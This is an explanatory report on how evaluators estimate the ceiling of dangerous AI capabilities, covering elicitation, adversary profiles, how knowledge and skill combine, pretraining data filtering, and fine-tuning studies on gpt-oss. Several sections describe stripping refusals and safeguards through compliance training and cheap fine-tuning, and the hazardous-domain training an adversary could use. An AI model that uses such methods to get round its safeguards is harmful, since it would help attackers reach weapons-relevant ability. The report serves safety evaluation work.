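# Estimating the ceiling of hazardous capabilities that combine pretraining knowledge and post-training skill

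## What does it mean to estimate the ceiling of a hazardous capability?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. AI companies run these tests on their own models, usually before release, and some governments have set up institutes that run them independently. The results inform decisions about who may use a model and how heavily its developer must guard it.

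Testing a model by typing in questions and marking the answers tends to give too low a score. The model may refuse, or it may have the relevant knowledge but fail because it lacks a tool that any competent attacker would supply. Evaluators therefore try to estimate a ceiling, which is the best performance a stated actor could get from the model with a stated set of enhancements and a stated budget. Elicitation means getting a model to show its best performance on a task, and the elicitation gap is the difference between the score a test obtained and the score that stronger elicitation would obtain.

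Timing makes the ceiling harder to estimate, because a language model learns facts mostly in the first stage of its training and learns to reason and act on them mostly in later stages. Many hazardous abilities are composed capabilities, meaning they need both the knowledge and the skill. A shortage of either can keep the score low, so a model may do poorly on a test because it has the knowledge but not yet the skill.

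### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer trains the model to predict text across billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a base model, which has absorbed a broad range of information but has not yet been trained as an assistant.

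Mid-training still trains the model to predict text, but on different material. Developers use it to add new knowledge and patterns of reasoning before they teach the model to follow instructions, according to *Safety Mid-Training* (2026). Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, then trains the model on examples of requests with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and the training process rewards the better ones. The reward may come from human preferences, or from an automatic check when an answer is clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics and much of programming.

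Safety training uses the same methods to teach the model to refuse harmful requests, so it is not really a separate stage. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes training on example refusals for the model to imitate and on pairs of answers with the harmless one labelled as better. The paper also cites evidence that this training has a shallower effect than pretraining. Most developers add it after pretraining, though *Safety Mid-Training* proposes moving part of it earlier. All the training that follows pretraining is called post-training. Strictly, the term includes mid-training, although developers often still call a mid-trained model a base model.

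Frontier companies publish little about their training runs, so a smaller open model gives the clearest picture of the sequence of training stages. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model of 16 billion parameters on 7.1 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). In mid-training, they used about 100 billion more tokens, roughly 1.4 per cent of the pretraining total, drawn from scientific and reasoning-heavy material. They then extended the length of text the model could handle from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000. Next, they instruction-tuned the model, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally applied reinforcement learning combined with guidance from several teacher models.

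Liu and colleagues released six checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, one from each of these stages. An evaluator can test any of them, but each score applies only to the checkpoint tested, and one saved right after pretraining lacks whatever the later stages teach. That omission has become more serious. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining.

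### What an evaluation decides

The procedure that Shah and colleagues describe starts with threat modelling, in which experts work out plausible routes from an AI system to severe harm and the capabilities a model would need for each one. They use this to set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer's policy or a rule requires stronger safeguards. Evaluators then choose tasks that should show how close the model is to the threshold.

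Evaluations of hazardous capabilities nearly always use proxy tasks, which are safer or easier than the hazardous task they stand in for. For example, nobody can ethically test whether an amateur with an AI model would succeed in building a biological weapon. An evaluator can instead give the model multiple-choice questions on the underlying science, have experts grade its written answers, or give it practical tasks to carry out on a computer. Human uplift trials compare how well people do a difficult but harmless task with and without the model's help.

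If the model does badly, the developer has evidence for an inability argument, which is safety researchers' term for the argument that a model needs no special protection because it cannot do the harmful thing. If the model does well, the argument fails and the developer has to rely on safeguards such as refusal training, monitoring, restricted access and tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A developer that underestimates the capability releases a capable model without protection, and one that overestimates it restricts useful work for no gain. Because developers cannot test continuously, they keep a safety margin between the measured score and the threshold to allow for gains they have not yet seen.

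On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. "Critical" is the top level in OpenAI's policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of company policies by the research nonprofit METR, quotes the definition: the level covers capabilities that bring a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new kind of threat, and it calls for safeguards even during development. OpenAI raised the alarm because it lacked convincing evidence of a low ceiling, and it did not need to demonstrate a catastrophe in the laboratory first.

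### The enhancements

Refusals are the first obstacle to remove, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could do the task. Developers can remove them by using a helpful-only model, which they train to comply with requests but not to refuse harmful ones. Outside testers without such a model must look for prompts that get past the refusals, as many attackers would have to.

Domain fine-tuning goes further by giving the model extra training on tasks from the hazardous field or close proxies, such as sets of questions and answers. The evaluator has to keep these training tasks separate from the tasks used for scoring, because otherwise the score may overstate what the model can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* includes this precaution.

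Tools extend what a model can act on. They usually include a command line, a way to run code, and internet access. A scaffold is the program around the model that lets it use tools over repeated steps, passes the results back to it and manages its memory. More elaborate scaffolds run several copies of the model that criticise one another's work, which is one of the techniques in the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*.

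An evaluator can also account for persistence by letting the model try the same task many times and reporting pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k is a fair measure when an attacker can easily see which attempt worked, such as when the task is to find a string of text hidden in a computer system. When success is harder to recognise, best-of-n is closer to real use. The evaluator draws n answers and keeps the one that a selector rates highest, so the result depends on the selector's judgement as well as on the model. Evaluators can also let the model reason for longer before it answers, which puts the computation into a single attempt instead of many.

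### Four different ceilings

Because each of these choices affects the score, there is no single answer to what the model can do. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes this point formally. The rate observed in an evaluation always depends on both the model and the testers' choices about how to elicit the behaviour, how to score it, which threat to consider and how to draw samples. Changing any of these choices can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

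A model's ceiling can mean at least four things, which an invented example helps to distinguish. Suppose a company sells online access to a model named Larch but keeps the weights private. The company tests Larch on 100 proxy tasks, and its policy requires stronger safeguards once the score reaches 50.

The as-released ceiling is the performance of the unmodified public version. Testers put each task to Larch once, through the ordinary chat window. Larch refuses 40 tasks, fails 48 and solves 12. This figure is of little use except for judging what a casual user gets today.

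The adversary ceiling is what a stated adversary could reach with a stated budget. For example, a group of three people, one of them a good programmer, might have $20,000, three months and a paid account. They could probably find prompts that defeat the refusals, download a scaffold and let Larch try each task ten times. The company imitates them by testing a helpful-only version with a similar scaffold and ten attempts, and the score is 38. If the adversary is instead a state agency that has stolen the weights and can fine-tune them on the domain, the score is 57, which crosses the threshold even though Larch itself has not changed.

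This is why evaluators need to describe the adversary before the test begins. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that they often leave the adversary implicit or specify it inconsistently, and compares writing the description in advance to the analysis plan that medical researchers write before a trial. It proposes describing the adversary's technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the domain, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. In the example, the agency has more of nearly all of these than the group of three. The theft of the weights matters separately, because it allows a kind of fine-tuning that the group could not achieve through prompting, however skilled they were.

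The next-stage ceiling is what the developer's own next round of training could reach. Larch's developer plans more reinforcement learning on long computer tasks, for ordinary commercial reasons. After that training, the same enhancements that gave 38 give 61. The developer can only estimate that number before the training, because no test on today's checkpoint can measure it directly. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses this problem by setting alert thresholds below its critical levels, to flag a model that might cross a critical level before the next full assessment.

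The absolute ceiling is the most anyone could ever get from the model, including with methods not yet invented. It cannot be measured. The results so far put it at 61 or higher, since anyone with the weights could in principle repeat the developer's extra training, but they set no upper limit. With enough data and computing power, someone could retrain Larch until little of the original remained, and the score would then mostly measure the retraining. A ceiling therefore has to be defined for a given budget if it is to describe a particular model.

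| Ceiling | Conditions for the invented model | Score out of 100 | Against the threshold of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | Public version, chat window, one attempt | 12 | Below |
| Adversary: group of three | No refusals, scaffold, ten attempts | 38 | Below |
| Adversary: state agency | Stolen weights, domain fine-tuning, scaffold, ten attempts | 57 | Above |
| Next stage | More reinforcement learning, then the same enhancements as for the group of three | 61 | Above |
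| Absolute | Anyone, any method, no limit of time or money | At least 61 | Above |

The scores don't have to rise in this order. A very well funded adversary might get a higher score from Larch than its developer's next training round would, and a new round of safety training could lower the as-released score below 12 while every other score went up.

Much apparent disagreement about a model's danger may come from mixing these figures. A company that cites 12 and a critic who cites 57 can both be right about Larch. Policies mostly aim at the adversary ceiling, and evaluators acknowledge that they may fall far short of it. Before it was renamed in February 2025, the AI Security Institute admitted that it had a long way to go before it could claim to reach anything close to the ceiling available to a well-motivated actor. The version of OpenAI's policy quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier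 AI Safety Policies* tells evaluators to approximate what the relevant adversary could extract, and describes any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use.

### How much effort is enough?

METR and Google DeepMind have each tried to define what elicitation should aim for. METR asks for a score that represents the full capabilities likely to be accessible with plausible amounts of post-training enhancement. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind use nearly the same definition, but instead of a "plausible" amount, they ask for enhancement comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out.

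METR's version directs an evaluator's attention to the failed runs, and DeepMind's directs it to the attacker. Under METR's guidance, evaluators read through the failed runs and sort them by how easily someone could fix the problem. A refusal, or a software bug that cut off the instructions, is weak evidence about ability, so the evaluator fixes it and runs the task again, or simply counts the task as solved. Muddled technical reasoning still counts as a failure if honest attempts to improve the model on practice tasks have not fixed it. Suppose that 7 of Larch's 62 failures in the test for the group of three came from such a bug. Under METR's rule, the score could rise from 38 to as much as 45 without anyone having to ask who the attacker is. Under DeepMind's version, the evaluator would have to ask, since a skilled group would find the bug in an afternoon and a novice might never notice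 it.

Both approaches have a weakness. METR's approach depends on a judgement about which failures are easy to fix, and METR described its sorting of failures as informed guesswork that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation. DeepMind's approach requires evaluators to know how much effort an adversary would make and then match it, which is difficult when the AI Security Institute allows several weeks for its most intensive tier of testing and an adversary may have years.

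An evaluator could try to avoid the difficulty by putting in more quality-adjusted effort than any likely attacker. Shah and colleagues think this is probably too conservative, and a poor use of effort that could improve safety elsewhere. They concede that a model's performance on a task can always be improved somehow, so elicitation has no clear end point, and they call the appropriate amount "an open question". Google's April 2026 framework, published a year later, still leaves the amount to judgement. It calls for "appropriate" scaffolding, inference compute and other augmentations, and says that other actors may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than the company puts into assessing the risk.

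## How do pretraining knowledge and post-training skill combine into one capability?

A simple formula shows why a model with plenty of knowledge but little skill can fail a test almost completely, and why a modest amount of further training can change that. Suppose a task has m steps. At each step the model must recall the right piece of knowledge, which it does with probability k, and then use it correctly, which it does with probability r. (This k has no connection with the k in pass@k.) If the task succeeds only when every step does, and the steps are independent of one another, the probability of success is:

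P = (k × r)^m

A model that recalls the right knowledge nine times out of ten (k = 0.9) might, early in post-training, use it correctly only half the time (r = 0.5). It then gets through a single step 45 per cent of the time and completes a five-step task 1.8 per cent of the time. If further training raises r to 0.95, it completes the task 45.7 per cent of the time. The model is then about 25 times as likely to succeed, although it has learned no new facts.

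| Skill (r) | Success over five steps, k = 0.9 | Success over five steps, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 9.9% | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 1.8% |
| 0.95 | 45.7% | 2.4% |
| 1.0 | 59.0% | 3.1% |

Knowledge limits what skill can achieve. With k = 0.5, even perfect skill gives only 3.1 per cent. Two models in the table score 1.8 per cent, one with good knowledge and poor skill and the other with the reverse. A test of whole tasks would not distinguish them. To score higher, the knowledgeable model needs only the kind of training that its developer was probably going to do anyway, while the skilled one needs knowledge that it may never get.

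### Why a late gain looks sudden

An evaluator might give the knowledgeable model 20 such tasks at intervals while post-training raises r at an even pace. On average, the model would complete fewer than one task at r = 0.5, two at 0.7, and nine at 0.95. The evaluator would see scores stay nearly flat and then climb steeply, although the underlying skill improved steadily.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, observed this pattern in small image generators. They trained a generator on pictures of shapes that varied in three ways (circle or triangle, red or blue, large or small), using four of the eight combinations, and then asked it for the other four. The hardest was a small blue triangle, which differed from every training combination in at least two ways. The generator had learned rough shapes and sizes by the fourth pass through the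 data, but it kept producing too much red, and the small blue triangle appeared only around the fortieth pass.

The researchers scored each picture by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right. When they added them instead, progress over the same training run looked smooth. So part of the suddenness comes from the choice of score, and an evaluator who also scores individual steps has a better chance of anticipating the rise. The whole-task score still matters, because most hazardous projects fail if one essential step fails.

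Okawa and colleagues also modelled how long a learner might take to acquire every ability a task needs. In their toy model, a task needs n separate abilities, and the learner has a fixed chance p of picking up each one at every time step and never forgets. After t time steps, the probability that it has all of them is (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n. With p at 5 per cent, the learner has an even chance of having any one ability after 14 time steps, but only a 3.5 per cent chance of having all five abilities for a task that needs five. That chance reaches 50 per cent after 40 time steps, or after 53 for a task that needs ten abilities. So once the learner starts to acquire the abilities, harder combinations follow fairly soon. The researchers found a similar but less clear order of learning with photographs of faces, and warned against applying results from small artificial systems directly to large models.

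### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that a model never recovers from an error, but models that reason at length often check their work. Suppose the model notices half of its mistakes in using knowledge and gets one more try at the step. Its chance of completing all five steps then rises from 1.8 to 5.6 per cent at r = 0.5, and from 45.7 to 51.7 per cent at r = 0.95. Checking also seems to help a model learn. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Gandhi and colleagues in which models that lacked habits such as verification and backtracking gained less from the same reinforcement learning.

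The formula also assumes that knowledge comes from memory. If k is 0.5 but a search tool supplies four fifths of the missing facts, the effective k is 0.9 again. For a model with r = 0.95, this raises success from 2.4 to 45.7 per cent without further training.

The independence assumption is also doubtful, because a model that knows one fact in a field probably knows related facts. In the extreme case, k = 0.9 could mean that the model knows everything it needs for nine tasks out of ten and nothing it needs for the tenth. At r = 0.95 it would then succeed 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 45.7 per cent the formula predicts.

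The number of steps doesn't fully measure difficulty, either. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Their models learned solutions that split the work evenly between sub-problems before they learned long, lopsided ones. Even among solutions of the same depth, one kind of lopsided structure remained fragile.

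### Putting steps together is a separate skill

Recovery, search and related facts all make the formula's estimate too low. But the estimate can be too high by an even larger amount, because a model that does each step well in isolation may not be able to do them in sequence.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated the two abilities in an experiment. They wrote 25 small functions that transform a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Their model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, could not have seen these names in pretraining or inferred from them what the functions did.

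In the first stage, the model worked through examples with each function's definition provided. The researchers kept the correct workings, deleted the definitions and fine-tuned the model on the rest, so that it had to memorise what each function did. This stage stands in for pretraining, since it supplies the knowledge. In the second stage, they hid the definitions and used reinforcement learning, rewarding only a correct final string. One copy of the model practised single functions and another practised pairs, in which the output of one function becomes the input of the next. The researchers then tested both copies on functions that neither had practised in the second stage.

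The copy that practised single functions got about 90 per cent of single-function problems right. It solved fewer than 25 per cent of pairs and almost no triples, whereas multiplying the success rates for each step would predict about 81 and 73 per cent. The copy that practised pairs solved 64 per cent of pairs, nearly 30 per cent of triples and about 15 per cent of problems with four functions, though it had never practised more than two functions together. Its scores still fell faster than multiplication predicts. One likely reason is that several functions lengthen the string, so later functions have to work on longer inputs than the model had learned from.

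Before practice on pairs, most of the model's errors came from ignoring one of the functions or misreading how they were nested. Afterwards it never ignored a function, and its most common error was to get a single transformation wrong. The type of training also mattered. When Yuan and colleagues had the model imitate its own correct answers to the same pairs (rejection fine-tuning), it reached only 15 per cent on pairs and never passed 2.6 per cent on triples.

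They then tested whether the skill of combining steps carried over to Countdown, which they did not use in reinforcement learning. A model that knew the basics of Countdown solved about 17 per cent of puzzles with three numbers. After reinforcement learning on string functions, including pairs of them, it solved 35 per cent. A model with the same string training but no Countdown basics failed completely.

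If this transfer holds more widely, a developer could raise a model's score in a hazardous field by training it on harmless tasks, provided the model already had the knowledge. The evidence is still thin because it comes from one small model and two symbolic puzzles, and even the best version solved only about 6 per cent of Countdown puzzles with four numbers.

Other experiments support the narrower point that practising skills separately isn't enough to combine them. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023), a small model trained on between 30 and 100 combinations of five functions handled 3,125 combinations almost perfectly when it worked step by step, but a model trained only on single functions could not combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) found a similar pattern in mathematics. Reinforcement learning on separate skills often raised accuracy on each above 69 per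 cent, but the models almost always failed on problems that needed two skills together. Transfer seems easier from combined tasks to individual skills, since *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on the former also improves the latter.

*Composition-RL* (2026) used larger models and chained ordinary problems so that the answer to one became an input to the next. On chains of three, a model with 4 billion parameters averaged 40 per cent after standard reinforcement learning and 69 per cent when its training included chains of two. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 58 and 78 per cent. The effect therefore extends beyond invented functions and very small models.

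### When can reinforcement learning supply the missing skill?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. If it only makes occasional successes reliable, an evaluator could find the later ceiling by sampling many answers from an early checkpoint, but if it builds new combinations of knowledge and skill, even a very large sample might miss them.

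There is good evidence for both. Qu describes a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues in which base models, given enough attempts, caught up with versions trained with reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues found the same on their easy problems, but on problems with five functions the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) ran a similar comparison using an artificial system of symbol-rewriting rules, where they knew everything the model had seen in pretraining. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts.

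*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) offers a way to reconcile these results. The researchers pretrained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on arithmetic word problems that took two to ten operations. They then applied reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty and counted an answer as correct only if every step was correct. On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning improved first-attempt accuracy but not pass@128, since the model could already solve nearly all of them within 128 attempts. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model could solve occasionally, raised pass@128, even on problems of 15 to 20 operations. The largest gain was 42 per cent. They argue that reinforcement learning produces such gains only when the practice problems are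 hard for the model but still within its reach.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues set the same arithmetic in two kinds of story. The pretraining data included the familiar kind at every level of difficulty, but the rare kind only in the simplest, two-operation problems. They then applied reinforcement learning to both kinds. When the rare stories had made up none or 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, the model failed to transfer its reasoning to them. At 1 per cent it succeeded, even on problems of 20 operations. If the same held for a hazardous field, basic facts that made up only a small share of the pretraining data could be enough for later training to build on. The exact percentage is unlikely to carry over from tiny models and arithmetic to large models and biology.

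*Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can fail to teach a model to combine skills it already has. The task chained together small algebra problems that the model could already solve individually. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems helped a great deal if the earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two, but brought no improvement if it hadn't. The paper notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to combine functions without seeing any worked examples of how to combine them.

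Qu's explanation is that reinforcement learning needs complete solutions to reward. In experiments with three small language models, some checkpoints could reliably carry out every part of a task but did not improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples of combining the parts made complete solutions possible, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains. This probably explains the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which their model could already solve some of the time, while the chains of three to five in *Select and Improve* may have been too hard to solve without the worked examples.

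Even a low success rate can give reinforcement learning enough to reward. Yuan and colleagues let their model try each training problem 16 times. If attempts are independent, the formula implies that a model with a 1.8 per cent success rate per attempt would solve a problem at least once in 16 tries about a quarter of the time. With a 0.1 per cent success rate, it would do so less than 2 per cent of the time. An evaluator who runs each task once could easily score both models at zero, even though reinforcement learning would find many more successes to reward in the first model than in the second.

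### What happens when the knowledge is missing?

A developer can try to keep k low by removing hazardous material from the pretraining data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models had the same design and the same amount of training text, about 550 billion tokens, but some learned from filtered data.

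The filter worked in two stages. It first searched each document for terms from a list related to hazardous biology. Documents with at least two such terms, about 8 per cent of the pretraining set, went on to a small language model that judged whether the content was of concern. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document flagged in the first, because they preferred losing harmless biology to letting hazardous material through. The two-stage version needed less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the model.

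The researchers measured the knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous biology. The unfiltered model scored about 50 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Filtering lowered scores substantially without any visible loss of general ability. The researchers also tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of related text, over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood this much better than models with safeguards added after pretraining, which typically fail within a few hundred steps. This is strong evidence that the filter kept the knowledge out rather than hiding it. Restoring the knowledge may still be possible, since 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 per cent of the models' earlier training data and a well-funded adversary could use more.

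Supplying the knowledge at the time of use was far easier. The filtered models could use relevant text when the researchers gave it to them, as a search tool would. Another safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material, helped against this, but no combination of safeguards they tried withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents. An evaluator who tests a filtered model without supplying documents will therefore underestimate what an adversary who supplies them could do with it.

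*Deep Ignorance* tests k almost exclusively. The researchers left out instruction tuning and asked only single questions, so the results show how much the models knew but give little evidence of how they would manage a long task. If the formula is roughly right, filtering could have a larger effect on such a task than on a quiz, because the missing knowledge would hurt the model's performance at every step. For the same reason, documents that supply the missing knowledge could help more on a long task than on a quiz.

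### Why did halving the biology data make so little difference to gpt-oss?

OpenAI got a less encouraging result with gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released in 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that the company filtered the pretraining data for hazardous content and cut several biology datasets by about half. They compared the model with OpenAI's o4-mini, which performed similarly on general benchmarks but had not had its biology data halved. They removed both models' refusals in the same way and expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but it did not. The biology scores of gpt-oss were in line with its general ability.

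These two findings are compatible, mainly because halving a body of text affects what a model learns much less than removing it does. Suppose that a fact appears in 40 documents and that a model has a 20 per cent chance of learning it from each one. The model is almost certain to learn the fact from all 40, and its chance is still about 99 per cent with 20 documents, but only 20 per cent with one. In this example, halving the data hardly changes k, while a strict filter changes it greatly. Okawa and colleagues found similar thresholds in their image generators, which needed a minimum number of examples before they learned to change a shape. Zhang and colleagues found a threshold between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the pretraining data.

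The two studies also differ in how well they isolate the effect of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues compared models that were identical except for the filtering. Wallace and colleagues compared two separate products, and any other difference between them could have hidden a loss of knowledge. gpt-oss is also much larger than the *Deep Ignorance* models and had extensive reinforcement learning, so it may have learned more from each remaining document and used reasoning to fill some of the gaps.

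Wallace and colleagues suggest that the result may also be partly good news, since adversaries might gain little from simply giving gpt-oss more biology text. That follows for the kind of text that the company halved, because the model had evidently learned most of what that text offered. The comparison did not test the hazardous material that the company tried to filter out entirely, so the conclusion doesn't extend to it.

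In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, two of whom led *Deep Ignorance*, consider both results and conclude that filtering can work but may be sensitive to how a developer carries it out. The evidence so far favours filtering an entire scientific field over a niche topic. It is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from less text, need stricter filters. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed, and without that figure an outside evaluator can't tell whether a "filtered" model is closer to gpt-oss or to *Deep Ignorance*.

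## What does fine-tuning add, from removing refusals to training in the hazardous domain?

Anyone with a model's weights can keep training it. Further training can stop the model from refusing, which reveals abilities it already has. Training in the hazardous domain may also add abilities it lacked. Evaluators try to imitate both kinds of training.

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper-resistant training can at best make removing them laborious. They report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Closed models are exposed too, since several studies they cite attacked safeguards through the fine-tuning services that companies offer.

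### Two ways to make a helpful-only model

A developer can avoid having to remove refusals by taking a checkpoint saved before the model learned to refuse and completing the training without the refusal examples. The resulting model matches the released one only if the developer also repeats everything else the released model learned after that checkpoint, which could be most of post-training. For example, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss learned to refuse during post-training, the same phase in which it learned to reason at length, browse the web and run code.

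A branch that stopped before that phase would have almost as much knowledge as the released model (k in the earlier formula) but would be far worse at applying it (r). It could therefore fail most of the long tasks that the released model would complete with its refusals removed. A developer that moved part of its safety training into mid-training, as *Safety Mid-Training* proposes, would have to branch even earlier and repeat even more training.

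The other way is to start from the finished model and add a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards it for complying with unsafe requests. OpenAI used this method for gpt-oss and for ChatGPT agent, a web-browsing assistant it released in July 2025, and describes it as highly effective. The model keeps most of its reasoning and tool skills, so its score applies to something very close to the released version.

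Even after compliance training, a model's score can understate its capability. Extra training can damage existing abilities, and Wallace and colleagues had to adjust the training settings slightly to preserve gpt-oss's scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A model may also comply without answering as well as it can. If the reward depends only on compliance, a vague answer to a hazardous question could receive as much reward as a careful one, and a benchmark of ordinary science questions would not reveal the difference.

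Some refusals may also remain after fine-tuning. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an April 2026 evaluation of the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 by researchers from several institutions, including the Anthropic Fellows Program and Brown University. They showed that an expert could cut the model's refusals on standard harm benchmarks from 100 to 5 per cent with about ten hours of work and less than $500 of computing.

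A remaining refusal rate of 5 per cent hardly affects results on single questions, but it could greatly affect results on a long task. If a model had a 5 per cent chance of refusing at each of ten steps, and the chances were independent, it would get through all ten without refusing only 60 per cent of the time. An evaluator who mistook the refusals in the other 40 per cent of runs for inability would set the ceiling far too low. In practice, refusals probably cluster on the most obviously harmful steps, so the evaluator has to read the failed runs to find out how much refusals lowered the score.

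Even a fully compliant model has only the domain practice that its general training included. If that training never involved a certain tool, compliance training won't teach the model to use it. A helpful-only score therefore represents an adversary who can remove refusals and do little else. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap between Safety Trained and Helpful Only LLMs*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, strips the safeguards from open models and measures the effect of that step alone, with a case study of biology knowledge in Llama-3 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters. To represent an adversary who can also train the model in the hazardous domain, an evaluator has to add domain fine-tuning.

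### Which adversary did OpenAI imitate?

Wallace and colleagues tried both kinds of training on gpt-oss before OpenAI released it in August 2025. Developers of earlier open-weight models had often reported how frequently the released version refused, which reveals little about how it behaves after retraining. Wallace and colleagues used a near-final checkpoint of the larger gpt-oss model, which has 117 billion parameters, so their scores differ slightly from those in the model card, which describes the release version.

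They assumed an adversary with technical expertise, strong reinforcement learning infrastructure, the ability to collect training data in the hazardous field, and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures (USD). The adversary could do a lot of further post-training but could not build a model of this level from scratch. To imitate this adversary, they used the reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models, and always ran gpt-oss at its highest reasoning setting.

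This is a generous allowance. According to the model card, training gpt-oss took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The adversary's budget is therefore of the same order as the cost of the original run, though a final run is only part of the cost of developing a model. The budget is an assumption about the adversary, and OpenAI left it to later work to estimate what the fine-tuning would cost.

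The researchers did not fine-tune for AI self-improvement, the third kind of risk that OpenAI's policy tracks. They thought gpt-oss was far from the relevant threshold and that its ordinary software engineering training had left only a small elicitation gap. They tested the released and compliance-trained versions on self-improvement tasks but did not train further to check whether the gap was small.

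For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI compared the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss with o3, an earlier model it had judged to be below "High" capability. High is the level at which OpenAI's policy requires stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches it by being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. If gpt-oss did no better than o3 even after hostile fine-tuning, OpenAI could argue that it was also below High. That argument holds only if the tests capture the abilities that matter and the fine-tuning comes reasonably close to what an adversary could achieve.

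### Biology scores rose, mostly through compliance and browsing

Compliance training brought refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero. For biology, the researchers then ran reinforcement learning in which gpt-oss could alternate between reasoning and using a web browser. The training data included public and internal question sets, browsing tasks, and laboratory protocols into which o3 had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find. They added the protocols because, in early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding such errors.

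They tested the modified model on four sets of questions. Most of the questions were harmless in themselves, and only Gryphon Free Response, which covers the stages of creating a biological threat, drew many refusals from the unmodified model.

| Test | Form | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers, marked against a rubric | 20% | Above | Lower |
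| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on things that experts seldom write down | 80% | Below | One point higher |
| ProtocolQA | Short answers on errors in published protocols | 54% | Below | Lower |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short answers on errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Lower |

The unmodified model scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it always refused, while the fine-tuned model did better than the experts. Much of this difference is ability that the refusals had hidden rather than ability that training added. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to compliance training and the browser. In the formula, browsing raises the effective k.

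Even after training on data aimed at its weakness in finding errors in protocols, gpt-oss still did worse than the experts. The skill may be hard to teach by this method, or the data may have been too few or too artificial, since o3 had made up the errors. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

The comparison with experts also depends on which experts an evaluator chooses. On Tacit Knowledge, the answers that most experts gave score 80 per cent. According to the model card, a single expert at the 80th percentile scored 63 per cent, and every model tested scored higher than that.

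SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biotechnology risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. The model card rates it slightly lower, reporting that SecureBio found it less reliable and less thorough than o3 overall. Wallace and colleagues warn that some of their error margins are several points wide, so small differences between models mean little.

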